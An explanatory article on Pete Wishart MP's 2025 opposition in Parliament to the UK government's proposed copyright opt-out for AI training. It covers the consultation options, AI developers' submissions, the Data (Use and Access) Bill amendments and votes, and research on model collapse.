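# Pete Wishart's opposition to the UK's 2024 proposal for an AI copyright opt-out

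## The December 2024 proposal, the case for it, and who Pete Wishart is

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a change to copyright law that would let companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on songs, books, pictures and other protected works without asking permission, unless the owner of a work had opted out. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and former professional musician, opposed the plan in the House of Commons throughout 2025. He wanted developers to get permission first, disclose which works they had used and pay for them.

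### Why training involves copying

A generative AI model learns from examples, often billions of them. Developers collect many of these with web crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what happens next. Whoever assembles a dataset may copy the works into it. The developer makes another set of copies by downloading the dataset, then cleans it by removing duplicates, standardising formats and compressing files, which can create more copies. During training, the model predicts something about each item, such as the next word of a sentence or the noise that engineers have added to a picture, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how close the prediction was.

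The finished model does not store the songs as files. Lawyers disagree about whether its internal numbers can still amount to a copy, but the 2024 proposal concerned the earlier copying done to train the model.

Copyright gives the owner of a work the right to allow or forbid copying. A company that wants to copy a song therefore needs a licence unless the law makes an exception. A licence is permission given before the use, usually for payment. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas or methods, only the way a person has expressed them. AI developers use this distinction to argue that a model extracts patterns from a work without keeping its expression, but they generally have to copy the work to extract those patterns.

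The legal name for this activity is text and data mining (TDM), which means copying and analysing large amounts of material by computer. UK law already had a narrow TDM exception, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which ministers added through *The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations* (2014). It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practical, and may not pass the copy on or use it for another purpose without the owner's consent. Contract terms cannot remove this right. A university team could therefore use the exception to study chord patterns across thousands of recordings, but a company building a music generator for sale could not rely on it.

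Some developers also pointed to section 28A, which covers temporary copies such as those a web browser makes when it displays a page. Even the government was unsure whether the section applies to AI training.

### One song under four options

The government's consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The consultation paper, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), set out the government's three aims. Creators should control their work and be able to charge for it, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and there should be more openness about what goes into a model. The paper compared four options, numbered 0 to 3.

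Suppose a songwriter in Glasgow writes a song, sings it, records it at home and puts it on her website. She owns every right in it. (On a commercial release, the tune, the words, the recording and the performances may all have different owners.) A company in London wants to use the recording to train a music generator.

Under option 0, the law stays as it is. The company needs a licence from her unless an exception applies, and she doesn't have to file or register anything. If the company copies the song without asking, she may never find out, because developers disclose little about their training data. If she does find out, she may have to go to court. She earns money if the company agrees a licence or she wins her case. Ministers rejected this option because creators would still struggle to enforce their rights and developers, especially small ones, would still face legal risk.

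Option 1 would require AI companies to get an express licence before copying any creator's work, even if they trained their models abroad and then sold the service in Britain. The government accepted that this would give creators a clear route to payment. But it also expected the rule to make the UK much less competitive than the EU or the United States, and to risk keeping some of the most capable models off the British market. It thought licensing might not increase at all if investment went elsewhere.

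Option 2 was a broad TDM exception. It would let an AI company copy a song for any purpose, including profit, and the songwriter could not refuse or demand payment for the copying. Singapore has a law of this type, and American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts judge case by case. Ministers thought Option 2 was highly likely to constrain the creative industries. It might also breach copyright treaties, which allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

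The government preferred option 3, a TDM exception with an opt-out, which officials called "rights reservation". Under this option, if the songwriter does nothing, the company may copy the recording from her website without paying her. If she reserves her rights in a recognised form that software can read, the company needs a licence, and she can name a price or refuse. One existing tool for this is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages.

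A fan may have uploaded a copy of her song somewhere other than her website with no reservation attached, and the government asked respondents what a developer should do about that. If she has signed her rights over to a record label, the label decides whether to opt out, and she has a say only if her contract gives her one. The Intellectual Property Office acknowledged complaints that such contracts often hide AI terms in broad or vague language. If several people hold rights in one work, a valid reservation by any of them would take the whole work out of the exception. She might also join a collective licensing body, which acts for many rights holders and shares out the fees. It could reserve rights and negotiate deals for all its members.

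The proposal included two further conditions. Developers would need lawful access to a work, which covers material on the open internet and material behind a subscription, where the owner can build the value of mining into the price. They would also have to disclose more about which works they used for training and how they obtained them, though the government left the level of detail open.

The proposal was modelled on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which permits text and data mining for any purpose on lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out, by machine-readable means if the work is online. The Intellectual Property Office called the European law "a useful precedent" but conceded that it was often unclear what counted as a valid opt-out, and that nobody could yet tell how far the rule had led to more licensing.

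Ministers promised in the paper to introduce the exception only alongside the opt-out and the transparency measures: "we would not introduce an exception without them".

### The case ministers made

Chris Bryant, the minister for creative industries, presented the plan to MPs on 18 December 2024. In his statement, recorded in the House of Commons' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he called the law "fiercely disputed". He said rights holders could not control the use of their work and developers could not tell what was legal. Waiting for court rulings would be expensive and might settle little, he argued, because courts in different countries could disagree and a single case might not clarify the law for the whole sector. Getty Images was then suing the AI company Stability AI in the High Court, and the government expected such disputes to take several years.

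Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, disagreed. She told Bryant that UK law was "totally clear" and that commercial companies had to license their training data. She had a point, because the consultation paper stated that copying works for training requires a licence unless an exception applies. The uncertainty was narrower than Bryant's phrase suggested. It concerned whether an existing exception applied and what UK law could do about copying in another country.

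That second problem gave ministers their best argument. Copyright is territorial, so if a developer copies the Glasgow song onto a server in the United States, American law determines whether it needed permission. A strict British law could therefore leave the songwriter unpaid while British start-ups, which cannot easily move their training overseas, bear the cost of compliance. Bryant warned that developers elsewhere might have scraped all UK content within two or three years. He wanted to "bring all that home", so that companies would train their models in Britain, under British law, on work they had licensed and paid for.

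Licensing was the other main part of the proposal. The consultation paper gave the example of a news publisher that routinely reserves its rights and then sells access to its archive, while developers use other, usually less valuable, material for free. Transparency would help owners find out who had used their work. The science department said in the written statement that launched the consultation, UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), that it hoped the eventual solution would provide "clear routes to licensing".

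However, the songwriter would gain only if two things happened. First, the exception had to draw AI training to the UK, because an opt-out in British law would not by itself bind a company that trained in America. Copyright was only one influence on where companies trained. The 2026 government report also lists computing resources, energy costs and support for small firms. Second, the companies that came had to want her particular song enough to pay for it when plenty of unreserved music was free.

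When Collins asked Bryant in the House of Commons for successful examples of an opt-out, Bryant replied that there were none and that this had to change. He had spent part of the previous weekend posing as various musicians and artists to see how they could reserve their rights, and found it "phenomenally difficult". Later in the exchange he suggested that with a simple enough system "opt out might look remarkably like opt in".

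### What the developers asked for

That prospect worried some AI companies. OpenAI asked for option 2 in its response of 25 February 2025, which appears in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). It argued that if rights holders could opt out easily and collectively, most copyrighted material might become unavailable, and only the richest companies, with large stores of their own data, could still train advanced models. Everyone else would, in its view, be back at option 0 with added transparency costs. OpenAI also expected to have to check for new reservations before every training run, and it objected that an opt-out would hinder tools that do not compete with artists, such as spam filters and medical research software.

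OpenAI accepted some limits on a broad exception. It said developers should use only lawfully obtained copies, should not redistribute them or use them for anything else, and should take reasonable steps to stop their models producing infringing material. It supported a separate law against unauthorised imitations of an artist's voice or likeness. It also argued that rights holders would still earn money from archives that are not on the open market and from partnerships like its own with news organisations. None of this would help the Glasgow songwriter much, because her recording is already on the open web.

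The trade association techUK was more willing to compromise. Its statement on the consultation, *AI, creativity, and copyright* (Walker and Verseckaite, 2025), described option 2 as the strongest for competitiveness but option 3 as a possible compromise and "the very minimum" the UK needed to keep up with the EU and others. Walker and Verseckaite wanted opt-outs that software could detect at the moment of collection, and no British copyright duties on models trained abroad. They cited estimates by UK Day One that a licensing-only rule would cost the economy at least £29.9 billion over five years, while a broad exception would add £22.16 billion, but gave no equivalent figure for option 3, the government's proposal.

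Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition made a similar case, and also preferred option 2, at a joint hearing of two Commons committees on 4 February 2025 (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She told MPs that founders compare Britain with the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and that a licensing system only the largest companies can afford would exclude smaller ones. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, answered that American fair use was far from settled, citing the number of lawsuits. The committees had also invited Google and OpenAI, but both declined to appear while the consultation was open. In its written response, Google backed a modified option 3 with a separate exception for research.

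Microsoft later argued to a House of Lords inquiry, in *Written evidence (AIC0012)*, that any opt-out should apply only to the training of generative models. Its software for detecting child abuse images copies photographs to make digital fingerprints of them, and an opt-out from all data mining could also cover that copying. Microsoft also considered section 29A too narrow for joint research by universities and businesses with a product in mind.

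The companies with the most to gain were divided over option 3, and several wanted a version of the rule that gave songwriters no veto.

### Pete Wishart

Wishart, an SNP MP since 2001, previously played keyboards in Runrig, a Scottish rock band known for its Gaelic songs. He also plays in MP4, a rock band of MPs from several parties. UK Music's *MPs Join Forces to Support Music Creators and Warn Against Copyright Changes* (2025) names him as co-chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Music, an informal group of members interested in the music industry. Performers hold rights in the recordings they play on, so the law under discussion covers his own past work.

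He had opposed a TDM exception before. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) reported that the previous, Conservative government announced plans on 28 June 2022 for an exception covering all purposes. The proposed exception had no opt-out, and TechnoLlama's *UK government publishes consultation on copyright and AI* describes it as much the same as option 2. Ministers dropped the plan in 2023 and turned to a voluntary code between the two industries, but Bryant complained that "nothing whatsoever" came from it.

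That spring, an early day motion, which MPs use to put an opinion on record, called on the government to scrap the exception and protect creative workers' rights. UK Parliament (2023) lists twelve signatories, eleven MPs from six parties and one independent. Wishart signed on 2 May 2023, nineteen months before the government proposed the opt-out, which he would later tell ministers "cannot work".

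## Wishart's case against the opt-out

Wishart made his case in the House of Commons during 2025, mostly between January and May. He often repeated himself, and some of his arguments depend on each other. His claim that unrestricted scraping would harm AI itself is much weaker than the rest.

### Proven growth and promised growth

Wishart gave the first speech on 27 January 2025, in a general debate recorded in *Creative Industries* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. He told MPs that Britain's intellectual property law was "the bedrock of our creative industries". He argued that the industries' success depended on conditions that let artists make a living, as well as on talent. Copyright helped to provide those conditions, he said, by securing credit and payment for artists' work. He warned that "we tamper with all of that at our peril".

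On 12 February, MPs debated the general principles of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, or Data Bill, which dealt mainly with the sharing and use of data. The government hoped the bill would bring £10 billion in growth. Wishart was sceptical, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. To show what was at risk, he pointed to the "real growth" of the creative industries, which contributed £125 billion to the economy in 2022 and provided 2.4 million jobs.

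The comparison is loose. The £125 billion is the sector's total output, not its growth, and it includes architecture and advertising, which rely on copyright less than music does. The £10 billion was a forecast for the whole Data Bill, which contained no exception for AI training. A fair test would compare what AI companies would gain from an exception with what creators would lose, but Wishart had neither figure and ministers had not published either. Alan Mak, the Conservative spokesperson, asked ministers that day why they had published the consultation without an impact assessment.

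Still, Wishart had a reasonable point about the burden of proof. When a large industry warns that a change would damage it, a government should have good evidence before going ahead. The sector's size also remains relevant to the argument. In March 2026 ministers put its contribution at £146 billion, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026).

### Taking without paying

Wishart's second argument was that the exception would let developers take for free what they now need permission to use. On 23 April, in a Westminster Hall debate on AI and intellectual property, he wanted the minister to tell the big AI companies that Britain's creative heritage was "not there to be plundered and taken for nothing" (Parallel Parliament, *Intellectual Property*, 2025). Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, had made a similar point in more legal terms in February.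 He said an opt-out "reverses the whole principle of copyright law", because owners would have to act to keep a right they already had.

"Plundered" describes option 2, the broad exception, better than it describes the opt-out. Under the opt-out, the government's preferred plan, the songwriter in Glasgow could still refuse. Wishart often spoke of "unfettered" mining as if she could not, because he didn't believe the opt-out would work. His charge of plunder depends heavily on that belief. But even if the opt-out worked perfectly, a songwriter who had never heard of it would lose a fee that she can ask for under the present law.

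In January, Wishart reminded MPs of a similar fight years earlier, when the threat came from online pirates and internet service providers, and many people thought everything on the internet should be free. He said this "absurd business model" had failed but left behind huge platforms that create very little and grow "rich and fat" on creators' work. Musicians complain of a "value gap" between what such platforms earn from music and what they pay for it. Wishart thought generative AI was a bigger threat than any of this.

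On 3 June Wishart returned to the comparison with Napster, a service launched in 1999 that let people swap songs without paying. He argued that Parliament had shown it could respond to such threats when it passed the Digital Economy Act 2010. The Act is a poor precedent for acting quickly, however. Bryant, who had read the old debates, told MPs on 10 June that ministers had published a white paper and brought in a separate bill before the Act became law, and that most of the Act never took effect.

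Bryant took a different lesson from the same history. Music had moved from Napster to Spotify, a licensed streaming service, and he wanted AI to move to a similar arrangement, "or to something even better". Both men were arguing for licences. But complaints about the value gap are partly about licensed platforms, so a licence doesn't guarantee a decent income. The comparison is also limited because a pirated song can replace a sale of that song, whereas a music generator makes new songs that may compete with it.

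When the Data Bill returned to the Commons for amendments on 7 May, Wishart said AI companies knew the content they needed was "immensely valuable" but had "spotted an opportunity to hoodwink Governments around the world" into letting them have it free (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). If he was right, an exception would be a bad bargain. A company that expects the law to change in its favour has little reason to negotiate a licence now.

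In support, the Labour MP Polly Billington said a colleague had asked people from the AI sector what they would like, and they replied, "We want the BBC archive, for free." The story is second-hand, and Billington named nobody. There is better evidence in OpenAI's response to the consultation, in which the company asked for a broad exception with no opt-out. Wishart called the big companies' submissions "a horror show". But he went too far in saying that AI companies refused to pay for anything, since Bryant had told the House of Commons in December that some newspapers had already licensed their content to OpenAI. The company was paying some copyright owners while lobbying for a law under which it would not have to pay most of them.

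Wishart remained worried about the government. On 16 October 2025, in an exchange published by Parallel Parliament (2025), he raised a remark by a newly appointed adviser to the science secretary that big AI firms "in practice will never legally have to" compensate creators. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, assured him that the government did not intend this.

### The "smokescreen" and the missing opt-out

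Bryant had justified the proposal partly by saying that the law was in dispute, but Wishart denied that it was. In January he shook his head when Bryant spoke of legal uncertainty, and later called the idea "just nonsense". On 12 February he said there was "no confusion about what is required in the law" and accused the government of creating "some sort of smokescreen" so that it could start to dismantle copyright. He thought only the AI giants had a problem with the law, because it got in their way.

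If the law is already clear, as Wishart argued, an exception would clarify nothing. It would take a right from copyright holders and give AI developers free use of their work.

In January, Wishart called the opt-out "clearly unworkable" and said nobody had explained how it would operate. By 23 April he was making a stronger claim, that it "cannot work" and that no technical solution was possible, citing the EU as proof.

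Bryant largely accepted the weaker claim, having admitted in December that he knew of no successful opt-out. In January he compared reserving rights with the scheme that pays authors when libraries lend their books. He said an author can register three or four titles without much trouble, but for a photographer, registering works is "a completely different business". If no technical answer emerged, he said, the government would "have to think again". Wishart had less support for the stronger claim, because a disappointing European system shows that the problem is hard but doesn't prove it can't be solved.

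Wishart also had some trouble with the European example. On 12 February he said he hoped to take his country back into the EU, and Whittingdale pointed out that "we would then be bound by its legislation", including the opt-out. Wishart replied that the European partnership was "a good thing", that Britain had contributed a great deal to EU directives on copyright and AI, and that they would have to disagree. Billington tried to help by suggesting that Britain could align itself with the European copyright directive without rejoining, and Wishart told her she was "spot on".

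Neither reply dealt with the opt-out. If Billington meant the 2019 directive, aligning with it would bring in the opt-out too, because Article 4 contains it. Wishart could have given the better answer that somebody can want to join a union while disliking one of its laws, and that a member country has a vote on changing them. He came close to saying so when he mentioned Britain's past influence. Whittingdale, who opposed the opt-out himself, had identified an awkward consequence of rejoining the EU, but not a reason for Britain to adopt the opt-out in 2025.

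### AI that feeds on itself

Wishart also argued that unrestricted scraping would be bad for AI. In the January debate he took up other MPs' warnings of a "model breakdown, where AI starts to feed on itself", and said Britain could expect this from unfettered development. He did not explain how it would happen. Max Wilkinson, a Liberal Democrat, had given part of an explanation earlier that evening, when he said that unpaid creators lose the incentive to make anything new, leading to a future of "infinite pale grey". Machine-made work would then fill the web, crawlers would collect it, and developers would train the next models on it.

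Researchers call the danger model collapse. Suppose a collection of 10,000 songs includes 20 in Gaelic. (Hansard (2025) records a colleague reminding MPs that day that Runrig, Wishart's old band, was the first to reach the UK top 40 with a song entirely in Gaelic.) A model learns from the collection and generates 10,000 new songs, of which 14 are in Gaelic. A second model, trained only on those songs, learns that Gaelic is rarer than it was in the original collection. The number may drift up or down in later rounds, but if it ever reaches zero, Gaelic disappears for good because no later model in the chain has an example to learn from.

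Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed a simple mathematical version of this process. Total collapse, where only one kind of output survives, is certain to happen eventually, but the expected number of rounds before it does grows in proportion to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, though rare material would disappear much sooner.

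Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed 28 earlier papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict. Many of the most alarming results came from experiments in which researchers threw away all the data after each round and trained the next model only on the last one's output. In practice, developers keep their old human-made data and add to it, and in studies that did the same, the error did not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic decline was unlikely. They did expect models to lose some rare material, often at the expense of minority groups, which gives a Gaelic songwriter more reason to worry than a writer of English pop songs.

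Other researchers are more worried. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that even a small share of model-generated (synthetic) data can cause collapse, and that a collapsed model is almost impossible to repair. They also report that mixing synthetic and real data can be safe if the synthetic share stays below a limit that varies with the task, and that keeping enough real data helps prevent collapse. The theory is unsettled on where the danger begins. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives conditions under which adding synthetic data to real data is safe. It also constructs artificial examples in which models collapse very quickly without those conditions.

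Experiments with language models suggest that the type of synthetic data matters a great deal. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When a third of the training text was web pages rephrased by another model and the rest was ordinary web text, models given plenty of data reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model were less useful, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. These tests covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so they cannot show what happens over many generations.

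By April 2026 synthetic data was a standard part of training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite web pages as tutorials and then trained small models on the results. Models trained only on the tutorials averaged 12.3 across a set of standard tests. The best ordinary web collection they tried scored 13.8, and a half-and-half mixture of tutorials and original web pages scored 14.3. They concluded that original web data "remains essential". Both halves of the mixture depended on existing material, because the tutorials were rewritten from web pages.

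Developers also try to keep unwanted machine-made text out of their training data. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) found theoretical support for cleaning data, watermarking a model's output and filtering it, but also cases where these defences can fail. Detection is also a problem, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse gave no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

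Wishart was right that AI developers still need human work. So far, the evidence is against his prediction of a breakdown, since models improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026 while developers were deliberately training them on large amounts of synthetic text. The argument is also in tension with his own policy, because an exception would give developers easier access to human work, at least at first, while a strict licensing rule might push them towards cheaper synthetic data. Scraping would leave AI short of human material only if unpaid creators stopped creating, as Wilkinson feared, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

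### What Wishart wanted instead

Wishart wanted developers to license works, pay for them and disclose what they had used. In February he said that clauses the House of Lords had added to the Data Bill would reveal who ran the crawlers and let owners know when, where and how developers used their work. On 23 April he asked ministers to separate transparency from the wider argument about copyright, so that they could act on it immediately through the bill. On 14 May he gave the practical reason for disclosure: "If we can see what has been stolen, it is easier to stop".

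He said much less about how licensing would work and pressed ministers to explain their own plans. Billington pointed to the difficulty on 7 May, when she said "all this will be for nothing" unless small creators had the power to give permission and receive payment.

Wishart did not oppose AI itself. "AI and creativity can work together," he said in the same debate. He told MPs that artists had used whatever technology was available for at least five decades, and that it was often the first thing they turned to in a recording studio. He thought it "absurd" to suggest that they would not embrace AI as well. Some evidence suggests that other artists share this attitude. In January Billington cited a poll by the Design and Artists Copyright Society, which collects royalties for visual artists, in which 84% said they would license their work for AI training in return for fair pay. The society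 has an interest in licensing, and agreeing to "fair pay" is easier than agreeing on a price, but the poll suggests that most of these artists are not trying to stop the technology.

Wishart's tone towards Bryant softened between January and May. In January he complained of the minister's "grumpy tone" when presenting the plan in December. He also admitted that his notes included an attack on Bryant for having already made up his mind, but said he now felt "a bit reassured". Later that evening he said Bryant was "trying his hardest to resolve a tricky question". In April he called the government "sincere" in wanting to satisfy both sides, and on 7 May he said the same of Bryant personally.

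By then he was directing his anger at Peter Kyle, the science secretary, for presenting the first statement in a "belligerent" way. Bryant had made the December statement, so Wishart had either misremembered or was thinking of another one. Wishart also called Bryant's approach "lackadaisical" given the size of the threat. He told Labour MPs who agreed with him that it was "no good just saying all the right things", and asked them to vote against their own government.

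## The Make It Fair campaign, the Data Bill and how government policy changed

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, almost every national daily newspaper in Britain ran the same front page. It was part of Make It Fair, a campaign developed by the News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers. The few exceptions included the Financial Times and the Racing Post, according to *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition to AI* (Maher, 2025).

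The cover said the government wanted to let big technology platforms use British creative work "without our permission or payment". A QR code took readers to a website where they could write to their MP. The cover text, as reproduced by the publishers' association ALPSP, did not mention the opt-out, which ministers thought would protect creators.

Newspaper editorials discussed the opt-out, and The Sun compared it to leaving a note asking the Hatton Garden burglars not to take the gold. Publishers complained that they would have to contact each AI company separately. The government wanted a signal that software could read, which would make this unnecessary if it could be made to work.

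Musicians released a protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, on the same day. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex organised it and told Classic FM that it contained "almost silence". More than 1,000 musicians put their names to it, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Hans Zimmer. The titles of its twelve tracks spell out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies."

In the House of Commons on 14 May, Wishart praised "the sustained campaign from our artists" and said it had helped his constituents understand the value of copyright. On 12 February, two weeks before the front pages appeared, he had already told MPs that he was "knocked out" by the number of emails he was getting on the subject.

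### The Kidron amendments

The campaign could not get MPs to vote down the opt-out, because it was only a proposal in a consultation paper. Bryant kept reminding MPs that no clause in the Data Bill contained it. To force a decision, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, had persuaded her fellow peers in January 2025 to add clauses on copyright and AI to the bill.

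These clauses, 135 to 139, would have made AI companies comply with UK copyright law wherever they were based. Companies would have had to name their web crawlers and the crawlers' owners, and tell copyright owners when, where and how their work was used. Creators would also have had a procedure for seeking redress.

Several of the clauses required ministers to write the detailed rules in secondary legislation, which Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. On 12 February, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, Bryant said he was surprised that Wishart was so keen on this, since Wishart normally opposed giving ministers such powers. Wishart replied that he would back a separate bill "in a flash" if it did the same job, but until he saw one, "this is all that I have got". Bryant's constitutional objection was reasonable, but he had no alternative bill to offer.

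The government removed the clauses in committee. Victoria Collins tabled them again on 7 May as new clauses 2 to 6, and Wishart called them "our very last chance" to give the creative industries some security. According to Parallel Parliament, Bryant objected that they pre-empted the consultation and gave enforcement to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, whose office he said lacked the skills and resources for it. He also said that new clause 2 was basically a requirement to comply with the law.

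He also objected that the campaign's supporters insisted the law was clear yet wanted new legislation, and said "those two things cannot be true at the same time".

Even if the law clearly requires a company to have a licence, it may do little for a songwriter who cannot find out that the company has copied her song. Whittingdale made this point on 22 May, in the debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), saying that owners can enforce their rights only if they know that somebody has breached them.

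### From five clauses to a draft bill

MPs rejected new clause 2, but the government added duties of its own, promising an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within 12 months. The bill then went back to the Lords and passed between the two Houses until they agreed on a text, a stage known as ping-pong. Kidron and her supporters asked for less as this stage went on, but the government won every vote in the Commons. The table uses figures from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025) and its pages on later votes, and from TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025).

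| Date in 2025 | What MPs rejected | With the government | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | New clause 2, on compliance with UK copyright law | 287 | 88 | Beyond the Vote |
| 14 May | Amendment 49B: rules making companies identify works and crawlers | 297 | 168 | Beyond the Vote |
| 22 May | Amendment 49D: looser disclosure rules, with a later deadline | 195 | 124 | Beyond the Vote |
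| 3 June | Amendment 49F: a ministerial statement and a draft bill | 317 | 185 | Beyond the Vote |
| 10 June | Amendment 49F again | 303 | 189 | TheyWorkForYou |

Amendment 49B to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* focused on disclosure. It covered any company whose AI service had a significant number of British users or targeted the British market, even if the company trained its model in America. If a company had used the Glasgow songwriter's recording, it would have had to give her an effective way to find that recording in its training data. It would also have had to disclose each crawler's name and purpose, and the legal entity responsible for it. Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies, and would have had a year to put draft regulations before Parliament.

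The Commons rejected this version on the grounds that it would cost public money. The elected House claims control over public spending, a right called financial privilege. Because it invoked that right, the Lords could not send the same amendment back. Wishart had never seen this happen in almost 25 years as an MP and suspected that it was a way to silence the Lords. Bryant answered that the Chair decides whether an amendment engages financial privilege, based on motions passed in 1671 and 1678. He added that the government would not waive it.

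The Lords tried again with amendment 49D, which called for companies to provide "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about the works they used and how they got them. To avoid the objection about money, the Lords wrote only that the regulations "may" provide for enforcement. Wishart told MPs on 22 May that "nothing could be fairer than that". The Chair ruled that the amendment still engaged financial privilege. Kyle complained that it contained no enforcement powers, even though the Commons had rejected over cost the Lords' previous version, which required enforcement with financial penalties.

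Amendment 49F no longer required regulations. It would have required the science secretary to tell the Commons how much copyright infringement was taking place, and to publish a draft bill on transparency, within three months of the government's report. Bryant said on 3 June that the first part was unnecessary because the report would cover it. He called the second part constitutionally wrong, because one session of Parliament cannot bind the next, and he knew of no earlier bill that had required ministers to produce another. Dinenage told him he was "dancing on the head of a pin". Ministers would have had to publish the draft bill, but Parliament could still have changed or rejected it.

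The Lords insisted on the same amendment. On 10 June Bryant warned that another round could kill the whole bill and put at risk the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to Britain. Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons did next.

Wishart was still asking for a compromise. He suggested locking Kyle in a room with Elton John until they came up with a solution. John had threatened legal action over the government's position. Wishart predicted that ministers would win the vote but said they had "lost the battle", because the public now understood what copyright was for.

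Wishart had spent a month urging Labour MPs to rebel, and several had spoken up for creators. On 10 June, 300 Labour MPs voted with the government and none voted against it.

### Weeks or years

Wishart and Bryant both said they wanted transparency but disagreed about how soon it could happen. "We cannot wait a year for reports or three years for legislation," Wishart said on 7 May. A week later he told MPs that there was no great technical problem and that transparency could "possibly happen within a few weeks".

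Earlier in that debate Bryant had told Dinenage that the amendment "would do nothing today", and he was right, because Amendment 49B allowed ministers a year just to produce draft regulations. Wishart's few weeks might have been enough for companies to name their crawlers, but telling every owner which works a company has copied is a much bigger job. Many files on the web do not say who owns them, and a song can have several owners. Bryant said that somebody prominent in music had explained to him in detail what transparency would involve for that industry, and had added that publishing would need something completely different.

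His other argument was about enforcement. On 3 June he asked what would happen if Parliament created a duty to disclose and companies refused, and whether it would need a new criminal offence. He wanted to settle transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement together, or "in the round", as he often put it.

This argument was good against a bare duty to disclose but weaker against amendment 49B, which would have used enforcement powers already in the bill. Bryant acknowledged that the amendment dealt with enforcement but complained that it left the details to ministers. His own approach also had no end date. When MPs asked for a timetable, he said "as soon as possible", and on 10 June he refused to promise a bill. Dinenage reminded him that the last government had brought the two industries together in a working group, which failed because the AI companies walked away. Kyle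 blamed the Conservatives for cancelling it.

Some Labour MPs proposed a compromise in which ministers would take a reserve power, to be used if companies would not disclose their training data voluntarily. Polly Billington offered a precedent on 3 June, in the debate transcribed by Westminster Brief. She said the "Napster clause" in the Digital Economy Bill had given ministers a power to act if illegal downloading began to hollow out the music industry. Wishart agreed, and said he did not understand Bryant's reluctance.

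A week later, Bryant made the accurate correction that a white paper and a separate bill had come before the 2010 Act. This did not answer Billington, whose point was about what the Act allowed ministers to do, not how it became law. Bryant's other point, that most of the Act never took effect, was a better reply, because a reserve power protects nobody if ministers never use it.

### What the Act required

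On 11 June, Lord Berkeley of Knighton tabled one more amendment in the Lords. It would have written into copyright law a duty for AI companies to list the works they had trained on and say how they had obtained them. Licensed works would have been exempt, which would have given companies a reason to pay for licences. The Lords accepted the government's version instead, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025 (Vaz, 2025).

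The Data (Use and Access) Act required ministers to report to Parliament on their progress within six months. Within nine months, cut from the original twelve, they had to publish an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation and a report with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. The proposals had to cover AI systems developed abroad as well as those developed in Britain.

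Wishart welcomed the government's last changes as "helpful and useful" but said they left out transparency. This criticism was slightly unfair, because the report had to make proposals on disclosure, but the Act did not require AI companies to disclose anything and left copyright law unchanged.

Bryant also promised meetings with a cross-party group of MPs and peers while ministers developed their plans. Wishart said he was "thrilled and excited" at the prospect of taking part. Dinenage called the group "a distraction technique".

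### The retreat from the opt-out

Ministers were giving up the opt-out even as they won these votes. On 14 May, MPs twice asked Bryant whether it was still the government's preferred option, and he said only that ministers were "open-minded".

Kyle went further on 22 May, telling MPs that he regretted holding the consultation while the bill was going through Parliament. He also regretted that naming a preferred option had made some people think he was taking a side before everyone felt heard. When a Labour MP asked him to confirm that the government had abandoned the opt-out, he said he had once believed it could bring the two sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case". He announced expert working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

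According to Parallel Parliament, Wishart called Kyle's speech a "Just trust me" homily and accused him of saying that copyright law was uncertain. Kyle denied this, and the transcript shows that he had called the law "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose". Whittingdale pointed out that the foreword to the government's consultation paper had suggested the law was uncertain.

In December Bryant had called copyright law "fiercely disputed", but by 3 June he was saying "we all agree that copyright law is clear", as Wishart had been saying since January. The government had dropped one of its main reasons for proposing the exception, though Kyle's words showed that he still wanted to change the law.

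Both ministers moved to the business department in September 2025. On 3 June the Conservative MP Sir Julian Smith had predicted that they would be promoted before any new copyright bill appeared. When Wishart asked in October about the new adviser's remark on paying creators, Nandy gave him an assurance but did not say what the government would do instead.

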